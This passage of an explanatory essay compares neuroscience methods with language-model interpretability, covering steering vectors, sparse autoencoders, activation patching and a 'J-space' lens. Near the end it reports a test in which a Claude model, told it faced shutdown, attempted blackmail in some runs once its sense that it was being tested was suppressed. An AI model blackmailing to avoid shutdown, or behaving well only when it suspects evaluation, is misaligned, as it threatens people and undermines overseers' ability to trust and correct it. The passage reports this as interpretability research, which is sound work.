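As with the selectivity penalty, a readable circuit in a weight-sparse model shows that a network can be trained to do the task that way. A standard model may do it differently, and Pagan's finding that trained networks used only a small part of the possible range of mechanisms is a reason not to assume that both kinds of model use the same one.

The distinction may matter less to someone who wants to oversee a model, though, because people could use the readable model itself. The important question is then how much making the model readable reduces its performance. Pushing units towards single classes made image classifiers worse, but limiting connections doesn't require a unit to stand for any class, so its effect on performance could be quite different.

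## Whether directions and subspaces explain language models

Before Arora and colleagues returned to single neurons, many researchers described language models by directions in the models' activity, often without asking which neurons or connections produce them. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took this approach openly from neuroscience. They likened the study of circuits to the Sherringtonian tradition, which in their view explains simple mechanisms well but struggles with complex ones. Their Hopfieldian alternative, representation engineering, starts from patterns of activity across many neurons.

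One of their arguments was that networks often keep working when researchers remove whole layers, which is incompatible with an account based purely on circuits. This argument is weak because a network with spare copies of a circuit would also keep working. Their experiments are more persuasive.

In "Representation Engineering" (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for directions that represent concepts such as truthfulness. They gave a model short texts, asked how truthful each one was, and recorded the activation vector just before the answer. They then subtracted these vectors in pairs and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

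They tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual scoring method picks the answer the model considers most probable. Averaged over three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model, this method was right 32 percent of the time. Asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer raised the average to 47 percent. Choosing answers by their position along the direction raised it to between 57 and 61 percent, depending on which examples they used to find the direction.

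Zou and colleagues concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that their wrong answers often contradict it. The first claim has decent support, since quite different sets of examples produced directions that worked about equally well. A good decoder isn't enough to support the second claim, but the researchers also changed the models' activity, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18 percentage points over the usual method. That is better evidence than decoding alone that such representations influence the answers.

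Representation engineering adopted only part of the Hopfieldian view. In the colour-or-motion task, the directions for colour and motion explained little until Mante and colleagues added a rule for how activity moves. Work on language models often identifies directions without adding such a rule. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024), for instance, describes reasoning as movement between "representation spaces", but keeps only the first principal component in each layer, so each space is a single line.

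### Adding and removing a direction

There is a simpler way to find a concept's direction. The researcher collects activation vectors from texts with the concept and from texts without it, averages each set, and subtracts:

w = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are (4, 2) and (6, 2) for two flattering replies and (1, −1) and (3, −3) for two neutral ones. The averages are (5, 2) and (2, −2), so their difference, w, is (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The readings along this direction are 4.0 and 5.2 for the flattering replies and −0.2 and −0.6 for the neutral ones. Now suppose the activation for a new reply is (2, 1).

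| Intervention | Activation | Reading along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add 5 units of the direction | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Remove the direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

If adding the direction makes the replies more flattering, activity along it can influence flattery. A drop in flattery after the direction is removed shows that the model was relying on something along it. Zou and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the researcher removes the concept completely and checks whether restoring only this direction brings the behaviour back.

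The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the flattering replies were also longer, w would partly be a direction for length. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept reduces this problem.

A classifier's direction can be worse for steering even if it is better for detection. In the first section's example of two neurons and four trials, the average responses to A and B differed by 4 for neuron 1 and by 0 for neuron 2, while the classifier's weights were +1 and −1. Making a response to B resemble a response to A requires raising neuron 1 and leaving neuron 2 unchanged. Adding the classifier's weights would also lower neuron 2, even though it fires equally for both stimuli on average.

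Researchers have used differences of means to study character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues, whose method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting a persona vector while the model writes suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has changed the model's character undesirably. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring activity along the vector.

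A follow-up study applied the method to the Big Five, a standard model of human personality with five scales. It extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each scale, and combined them to control several traits at once. Five vectors would be enough if opposite traits always lay in opposite directions.

Combining vectors has side effects unless they are nearly perpendicular. If the directions for two traits have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also raises the reading for the other by 2. Even a vector that reliably increases or decreases flattery does not explain how the model comes to flatter some users and not others.

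### Learned features against simple directions

A difference of means finds a direction for a concept the researcher already has in mind. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, would also find features nobody had thought to look for. In early steering experiments, Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, found one dictionary entry for anger that steered GPT-2 XL better than an existing anger vector, but their results for a vector that made the model write about weddings were mixed.

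*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from the labels of an existing set of sparse autoencoders, so each one had a dictionary entry that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, the supervised methods could learn from 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not, all written by another language model.

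In the detection task, each method had to recognise new texts that contained the concept. Some of the texts without it were deliberately misleading, because they used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while an intervention pushed it to mention the concept. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for mentioning the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

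score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The measure penalises a method that fails on one count even if it succeeds on the other two, so a fluent, helpful reply that never mentions the concept gets 0 rather than its ordinary average of 1.33.

Telling the model to mention the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning. Differences of means were among the best methods for detecting concepts, and they did better than sparse autoencoders at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns a single direction for both tasks, and it was competitive on each.

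These scores measure control rather than explanation. Prompting won the steering comparison without revealing anything about the model's activity. Detection is a closer test of whether a direction represents a concept, and the simple directions did better than the dictionaries on that test too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. Linear probes, which use the whole activation vector, did better than classifiers that use a few meaningful features from sparse autoencoders, although the latter might be expected to cope better with the change. The team then reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

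*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result. Sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve it.

One objection to the negative results is that the experiments also test a second assumption, that a classifier generalises better if it depends on a few sensible concepts. If that is false, even a perfect dictionary would fail. This is a fair reason not to treat the DeepMind result as proof that the features are wrong. But it doesn't help someone who wants to detect harmful requests, because a linear probe worked better and takes less compute.

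Other studies test more directly whether the dictionaries contain the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on trained language models and on models with random weights. A random network probably gives similar activations whenever the same word appears, and a dictionary entry that responds to that word is easy to label. The label then reflects a pattern in the text rather than anything the network has learned.

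AxBench's conclusion about steering has since become less clear. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the dictionary entries had poor labels. An entry labelled "baseball" that responds to scores of any kind would fail a test of steering towards baseball, even if it represented scores well.

They relabelled the entries of autoencoders for the larger Gemma model, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums whose users had tagged each post by topic. The procedure went roughly like this:

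1. Measure how often each dictionary entry is active in each post.
2. Compare this with the tags, ignoring any tag with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Discard entries that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best matches between an entry and a tag.
5. Choose a steering strength for each match and test it on instructions not used for that choice.

On several forums, steering with these entries came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It was still worse than prompting. Leaving out step 3 made little difference, so entries chosen only because they were active in the right posts usually also pushed the model towards the right topic. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, since an entry can correlate with a topic without influencing the output.

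The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the autoencoders, because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts and the new concepts were simpler. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, so LoRA might have too. The procedure also kept only its 50 best matches, whereas AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested whatever entry belonged to each. The results show that some dictionary entries are good steering directions, but they don't show that a typical entry is, or that an autoencoder will contain one for a given concept.

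Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) why the team had stopped trying to understand models completely and now prefers work it can test on practical tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether its Claude models recognise when they are being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

### A swap that creates its own effect

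Steering can push activity into states the model never normally reaches. Activation patching is a more careful intervention that uses only values the model has produced itself. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, A and B, and replaces part of the activity for A with the corresponding part for B. If the output changes to the output for B, that part seems to carry the relevant information, although this inference can fail when the part is a direction.

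*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) explained how, using a simple example with two units. The first unit's activation is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing in the network uses it. The second unit drives the output, but its activation is 0 for both inputs. So neither unit explains how the network distinguishes A from B.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the two units' axes. The activation for A is (1, 0), which splits into (0.5, 0.5) along this diagonal and (0.5, −0.5) at right angles to it. The activation for B is (−1, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (−0.5, −0.5). Combining B's diagonal part with the rest of A gives

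(−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second unit has gone from 0 to −1, so the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal carries the information about A and B, although the network was not using either unit to tell them apart. The first unit differed between the inputs, and the patch turned that difference into activity in the second unit.

The same thing can happen with a subspace of several dimensions. It requires one part of the activity that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and another part that affects the output but is normally inactive. In a layer with thousands of units, both probably exist for many features. Researchers who search for the direction that changes the output most are especially likely to find a combination of the two.

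Using the difference of means as the direction avoids the error in this example. The average activations differ by (2, 0), so the direction lies along the first unit's axis, and patching along it changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) without affecting the output. The researcher can also patch the two units separately. Neither patch changes the output here, which should make the researcher suspicious of the diagonal direction.

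A defender of subspace patching can answer that the second check is too strict. Suppose both units have an activation of 1 for A and −1 for B, and the output depends on whether their sum is positive or negative. Patching one unit gives a sum of 0, which is neither, while patching the diagonal reverses the output. The diagonal carries the information here. To tell the two networks apart, the researcher has to check whether the part that drives the output also varies with the feature in normal use. The result depends on which inputs the researcher tries, because a unit that is quiet on one set of texts may be active on another.

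### Counts on a curve

A single direction suits a quantity that varies along a line, such as how flattering a reply is. Other quantities may need more than one direction. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. The model needs this count to break lines at a consistent width.

A hypothetical example shows how a curved representation affects the methods above. Suppose two units represent character counts from 0 to 90 as positions on three-quarters of a circle, with 3 degrees per character.

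| Count | Angle | Activation | Push needed to add 30 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 30 | 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 60 | 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 90 | 270° | (0, −1) | Outside the range |

The first unit's activation is 0 at character counts of both 30 and 90, so it cannot distinguish them. Any other single direction has the same value, or nearly the same, at a different pair of distant counts. Steering with a fixed vector also cannot add 30 to every count, because the vector that adds 30 at the start of the line is the exact opposite of the one that adds 30 at a count of 60.

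Two directions are enough to locate any count in this example, so a subspace contains the whole representation. But the curve determines the order of the counts and the distances between them. A sparse autoencoder could divide the curve into any number of dictionary entries, as it could with a compass heading, and none of those entries would show that the counts belong to one curve.

### Directions for words the model might say

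Most of the methods so far start with a concept and look for its direction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started with the model's output. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They worked with Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5.

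The method, called the Jacobian lens, depends on an average of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector in a middle layer, and h_final is the vector in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. J predicts how a small change in h will usually affect the last layer, and the model's output weights convert this effect into a score for each token. If the same change raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, the two effects average to 0. So the lens mostly picks out directions that raise a word's score in general and misses effects specific to one context.

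Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. They use the term "J-space" for the set of states that a small number of these directions can form with positive weights. Despite the name, it is not a subspace in the sense used above. The J-space is limited by how many directions may be active at once. Without that limit, the directions could together reach every point in state space, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions.

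In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, any point in the plane is a positive combination of two of the three directions. But if only one feature may be active at a time, the allowed states form three separate rays. These rays don't form a subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, and adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point on neither.

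The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop a version of the theory that describes how neurons could implement such a workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts, they stress that the J-space shares all its units with the rest of the model's activity. Their theory predicts that the brain, by contrast, has specialised workspace neurons with long-range connections.

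Swapping one direction in the J-space for another can change a model's answer. A model has to identify the animal before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

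They then tested whether an ordinary concept direction would have worked as well. For each unstated step, they averaged the activity over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all steps, which is close to a difference of means. They split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

| Part exchanged | Share of the vector's variance | Trials with the predicted answer |
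|---|---|---|
| J-space part | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the difference between the averages therefore had little direct effect on the answer. The remainder worked mainly when later layers could turn it back into J-space activity. A researcher who judged the vector only by how well it detects a concept could easily assume that the large part was the important one. Langdon and Engel had found a similar gap between what a decoder could read and what the network used in the colour-or-motion network.

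The definition of the J-space guarantees part of this result. The lens selects directions because they affect the model's later words, so they should change answers more than the rest do. The stronger evidence is that the effect depends on the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named the language correctly, but it said French after the "Spanish" direction was swapped for the "French" one. The same swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

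Line-breaking also did not rely on the J-space. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, number words did not appear in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can represent the same count differently for breaking lines and for answering questions, and a direction that controls one behaviour need not control the other.

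Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. On arithmetic word problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

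In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda offers a reason to expect such directions. If many parts of a network produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a single shared direction means that each pair doesn't need its own code. Sharing has no such benefit when only one circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, so that concept may have a private direction. Nanda reports that his team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. But he is not convinced by all the finer claims about the J-space and suspects that some won't hold in other models.

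The weights also provide some evidence of sharing. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but it amplified the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this measure approximate because the amplification in practice depends on what else is active. Still, it is evidence that the network processes some directions differently, regardless of which ones a researcher chooses.

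A model can also respond differently to the same direction at different layers within a single pass. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, activity moved smoothly from one country's state to the other's. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed near the first country's state and then jumped to the second's. A small push along a direction may therefore do nothing while a slightly larger one changes the answer, so testing only one strength can mislead researchers about what the direction does.

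The lens can also help researchers study a model's behavior. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as the model read the emails. Without intervention, the model said the situation was a test in 71 percent of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed these directions, it said the situation was a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

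This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, although a general disturbance from removing so many directions could also have contributed to the result. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues warn against relying on the lens to reveal every harmful plan. A behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

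## Which differences between brains and artificial networks limit the lessons

In an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit and weight exactly, change any of them and rerun the same input. For example, they can replace the network's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" and ask the same question again, which nobody can do in an animal's brain. Neuroscientists often have to stop at a correlation because they recorded only a few hundred cells out of millions and couldn't control them. Neither reason justifies stopping there when studying an artificial network, unless a company keeps the model's internals private.

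In the first section's example, a non-selective neuron was useful only if the next cell subtracted its activity, and a recording couldn't show whether it did. In an artificial network, researchers can check this by looking up the weights. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests building probes that resemble the real connection between two components, instead of using whichever probe decodes best.

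Even with full access to every unit in a network, researchers see only how the units respond to the inputs they choose to test. The network may also compensate for an intervention, an effect He and colleagues call self-repair.

### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether neuroscience's methods would work if researchers had perfect access to the system they were studying. They used a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console that included all 3,510 transistors and their connections. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. A good method should lead towards that description.

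They first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still reached its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all of the games from reaching it, while disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. A further 186 were each necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

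Removing a transistor could make only Donkey Kong fail even if the transistor has nothing to do with that game in particular. As an invented example, suppose the transistor carries a 1 to the next column when the chip adds binary numbers. Without it, 2 + 1 still gives 3, because 10 + 01 needs no carrying, but 3 + 1 gives 2, because 11 + 01 comes out as 10. If Donkey Kong happens to be the only game that adds 3 and 1 while starting up, it is the only one that fails.

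The other methods gave results that looked much like findings about brains:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors were strongly tuned | The examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations between pairs of transistors | Very weak, although the group was far from independent | The chip's interactions are very simple |
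| Average activity of a region | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the reverse effect in Pitfall | Each affects the other |
| Reduction to six components | Some followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

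Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain. Their result from a simulated chip is a serious warning about tuning curves and about components that happen to match a known variable. It is weaker evidence that the same methods fail on brains, because brains have many types of cell and far more redundancy than a chip. The simulation also covered only the start of each game, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data.

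The chip is also a harsher test than a trained network would be, because its games are stored in memory rather than in the transistors, which would run any other program too. Training encodes a task in a network's weights, and some units may specialise in it. A language model lies somewhere in between, since its prompt sets the task but it uses the same weights for every task.

Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also thought it would have helped to know in advance to look for adders. Both are feasible in a language model. For example, the test of "is" against "are" isolated one small computation, and the researchers knew what a correct solution had to do.

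### Variation between pictures instead of noise

An ordinary trained network has no trial-to-trial noise, which removes one reason for studying populations. Averaging the responses of a hundred noisy neurons with the same tuning gives a steadier signal than one neuron does, but a hundred identical units in an artificial network provide no more information than one.

The argument that non-selective neurons help by cancelling shared noise survives in a different form. Suppose a network has to separate cats from dogs in pictures of varying brightness, and two of its units have the activations

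a₁ = s + b

a₂ = b

Here s is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and b is the picture's brightness, which varies in the same way for both animals. As with the pair of units in the first section, the second is not selective for the class, but subtracting it from the first leaves s, which separates every cat from every dog.

Differences in brightness between pictures take the place of noise. The earlier formula for the gain in information, 1/(1 − ρ²), still applies if ρ is the correlation between the two units across pictures of one class and both classes vary in the same way. These correlations can be much higher than the 0.2 or less typical of cortex, because the units respond to the same picture and add no noise of their own. At a correlation of 0.9, adding a flat unit multiplies the information by 5.3.

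But brightness is a property of the picture, while much of a neuron's noise is unrelated to the stimulus. If the network also has to estimate the time of day, brightness becomes part of the signal and the second unit counts as selective. It therefore makes sense to call a unit non-selective only for a particular question.

The correlation also depends on the pictures. Suppose the second unit actually measures how pale the background is, which always matched the overall brightness in the training pictures. If the two vary independently and by equal amounts in new pictures, subtracting the second unit from the first leaves s + b − w, where w is the paleness of the background. The unwanted variance is then twice that of the first unit alone, so the network would be more accurate if it ignored the second unit. Noise correlations in a brain can change too, for instance with the animal's engagement,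 but researchers who change a network's test pictures can easily change these correlations without noticing.

The argument doesn't apply to a single picture, because there is no variation to cancel. If the network gets that picture wrong, it will get it wrong every time.

The experiment proposed earlier for mice, holding a flat cell's spike count at its average, is easy to do in a network. If the next layer relies on the subtraction, fixing a₂ at its average should lower accuracy even though a₂ alone carries no information about the class. As He and colleagues point out, researchers can also add as much randomness to a network as they like, so they could test how well the network cancels internal noise.

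### Where a unit's own axis is special

Single units are natural things to study in a ReLU layer because rotating the axes would change what the layer computes, as it would in the image networks that Khosla and colleagues compared. For example, the ReLU turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the state by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Single neurons are natural things to study for a similar reason, since each one fires according to its own threshold and affects other cells mainly through its own spikes.

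Much of a transformer works differently. Its blocks communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every block reads from and adds to. In simplified form, a block does this:

x_new = x + B f(Ax)

A reads from the stream, f is whatever the block does internally, and B writes the result back. Suppose a researcher rotates every state x by a matrix R, and replaces A with AR⁻¹ and B with RB. The block then reads AR⁻¹Rx, which equals Ax, so its internal activity is unchanged and it writes back a rotated version of the same result. If the researcher also makes matching changes at the input and output, the model produces exactly the same text. Layer normalisation, which rescales x before each block, complicates the algebra slightly. Nothing in the calculation makes the individual numbers in x more meaningful than directions that combine several of them.

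In practice the numbers are not quite interchangeable. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual method of adjusting weights during training. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes.

The choice of axes affects what a network learns when it is trained with Adam. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss depends on that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.0 and 7.1. Adam again takes equal steps along both axes,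 but in the original axes the combined step is in the direction (1.41, 0).

Two experiments support this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a small language model trained without Adam had no special axes in its residual stream. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) applied Adam's adjustments along rotated axes, which effectively eliminated the extreme activations that otherwise appear on particular axes.

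The special axes may bring no benefit. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes a small problem in which rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left gradient descent's solution essentially the same. Across twelve versions of the problem, the original axes gave Adam no systematic advantage.

Separately trained models might still develop the same axes, but the evidence conflicts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine small language models that differ only in their random starting points. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed completely on another, but it captured 85 to 99 percent of the variance once a single rotation aligned the two models. The rotations looked random. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that individual axes carry information that is lost when researchers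 ignore the choice of axes, although some rotations align models better than the original axes do.

These findings may be compatible. Part of the first study's evidence for randomness was how far each rotation was from one that leaves the axes unchanged. That distance would be almost the same if the second model had exactly the same axes in a different order. Reordering doesn't affect the test that Khosla and colleagues used on brains and image networks, because it compares each unit with its best match, wherever that is.

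Lessons from single neurons therefore transfer best to units that a nonlinear function treats separately, such as those inside a transformer's MLP blocks. Image classifiers are a particularly good case. *Contravariance Theory* notes that their early layers develop units tuned to small striped patches, much like cells in the primary visual cortex, even though training rewards only the final answer. Applying the nonlinearity to each unit separately gives features a reason to line up with units, but Elhage and colleagues caution in their work on superposition that features often fail to do so.

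Researchers have good reason to start with directions when they study the residual stream. The population doctrine arguably suits the residual stream better than it suits the cortex, because the residual stream is a shared space whose axes hardly matter, and the cortex has no obvious equivalent.

### Time, layers and words

Fixed-point analysis could find the line attractor in the colour-or-motion network because a recurrent network applies the same rule at every step. If the rule is to halve the state, 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and the state settles towards 0. A transformer's layers each have their own weights. If the first layer halves the state, the second doubles it and the third adds 3, then 8 becomes 4, 8 and 11. No state stays the same through all three layers, and the calculation ends after the last layer whether or not the state has settled. Plotting a transformer's activity from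 layer to layer gives a path that looks like a neural trajectory, but each step follows a different rule.

Successive tokens are more like moments in time, because the model applies the same weights to each of them. But a monkey adding up evidence has to keep the total in its brain's present state, whether in ongoing activity or in changed synapses, while a transformer stores activity from earlier tokens, which its attention blocks can read directly. If asked whether most of twenty listed clicks were high or low, it could look back at all twenty at the end without needing a running total, so it may not have the problem that a line attractor solves. A transformer is more like a recurrent network when it writes out its working, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

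Networks that run through time offer a better test of which properties a brain might share. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks had four designs, two kinds of nonlinear function, three sizes and various training settings. The first task was to remember the latest value of each of three on–off inputs, the second was to produce a wave of a given frequency, and the third resembled the colour-or-motion task.

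The team first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align one network's responses with another's. The results depended heavily on the networks' design and nonlinear function. In the third task, an untrained network and a trained one could even be more alike than two trained networks with different nonlinear functions. A high score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that two systems solve a task in the same way.

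The fixed points were much more alike. The memory task has 2³ combinations of values to remember, and a typical network had eight stable points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them directed activity from one corner to another when an input changed. The team drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with links showing where activity went after a small push. These graphs hardly differed between designs.

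In the task with two contexts, every network design developed an approximate line attractor, but the simplest networks accumulated evidence along one direction while the more complex ones used many. The arrangement of points on the line also varied with the nonlinear function. The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so in the memory task the team excluded the less than 10 percent of networks that had an unusual number.

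This is a good reason to compare dynamics as well as geometry when matching a network to a brain. But the task accounts for part of the agreement, since a network that must hold any of eight memories needs about eight stable states. All the networks were trained by gradient descent, and Pagan and colleagues found that this method produces only some of the possible solutions. The three mechanisms they described for rats all move activity along a line attractor, so two animals could share a line attractor and still select the relevant evidence differently.

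### Strong signals and important ones

A researcher with access to every unit still has to decide what to look at, and usually starts with whatever varies most. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show that this can be misleading. They discuss a small network that learned to make two independent yes-or-no judgements about the same input, one based on a simple linear feature and the other on a highly nonlinear one. The network made both judgements perfectly on new inputs, and its output layer read both in the same way. But in the layer before the output, the linear feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5 percent.

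A cut-off at 0 separates signals of 1 and −1 as reliably as signals of 3 and −3, but the larger signal has nine times the variance. A researcher who kept only the first principal component would probably miss the hard feature, just as they would have discarded the stimulus in the example of two neurons and four trials.

The same bias affects comparisons between systems. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists often use to compare models with brains, checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other. By this measure, a network that made both judgements was very similar to one that made only the easy judgement, and very different from one that made only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks, even though the networks trained on easy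 tasks could not do the hard ones.

Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also be represented in several incompatible ways. The table shows two ways to work out whether exactly one of A and B is true:

| A | B | Network 1: "A or B" | Network 1: "A and B" | Network 2: "only A" | Network 2: "only B" |
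|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False | True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True | True | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 subtracts its second unit from its first, and network 2 adds its two units. Both networks always give the right answer. But network 1's units don't show which of the two inputs is true when only one is, and network 2's units don't show whether neither input is true or both are, so no decoder could fully predict either network's activity from the other's.

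This matters for brains because neuroscientists often use how well one person's brain activity predicts another's as the highest score a model could reach, and treat the activity this doesn't predict as noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this supposed noise may include real computations that two brains carry out in incompatible ways. Nobody knows how strongly brains favour easy features. The researchers cite similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, but they could measure the bias only because they chose the features themselves.

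Interventions are of limited help because researchers usually choose what to change with the same biased tools, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. A large change along one direction can also mask the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of it the known representations fail to explain. In this example, a researcher who removed the easy feature would notice that the network still made the hard judgement. This approach is far more difficult to apply to an animal, or to a language model whose possible behaviours nobody can list.

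In the worst case, a system might have no readable representations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every step is correct but every intermediate state looks meaningless. It is too slow for many practical uses, which is one reason to doubt that brains or trained networks do anything so extreme.

### Asking the same question at several levels

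He and colleagues think researchers on both sides should organise their work by the three levels David Marr proposed for studying vision. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register adds prices. It might add digits from right to left and carry, and the same procedure can run on gears or silicon.

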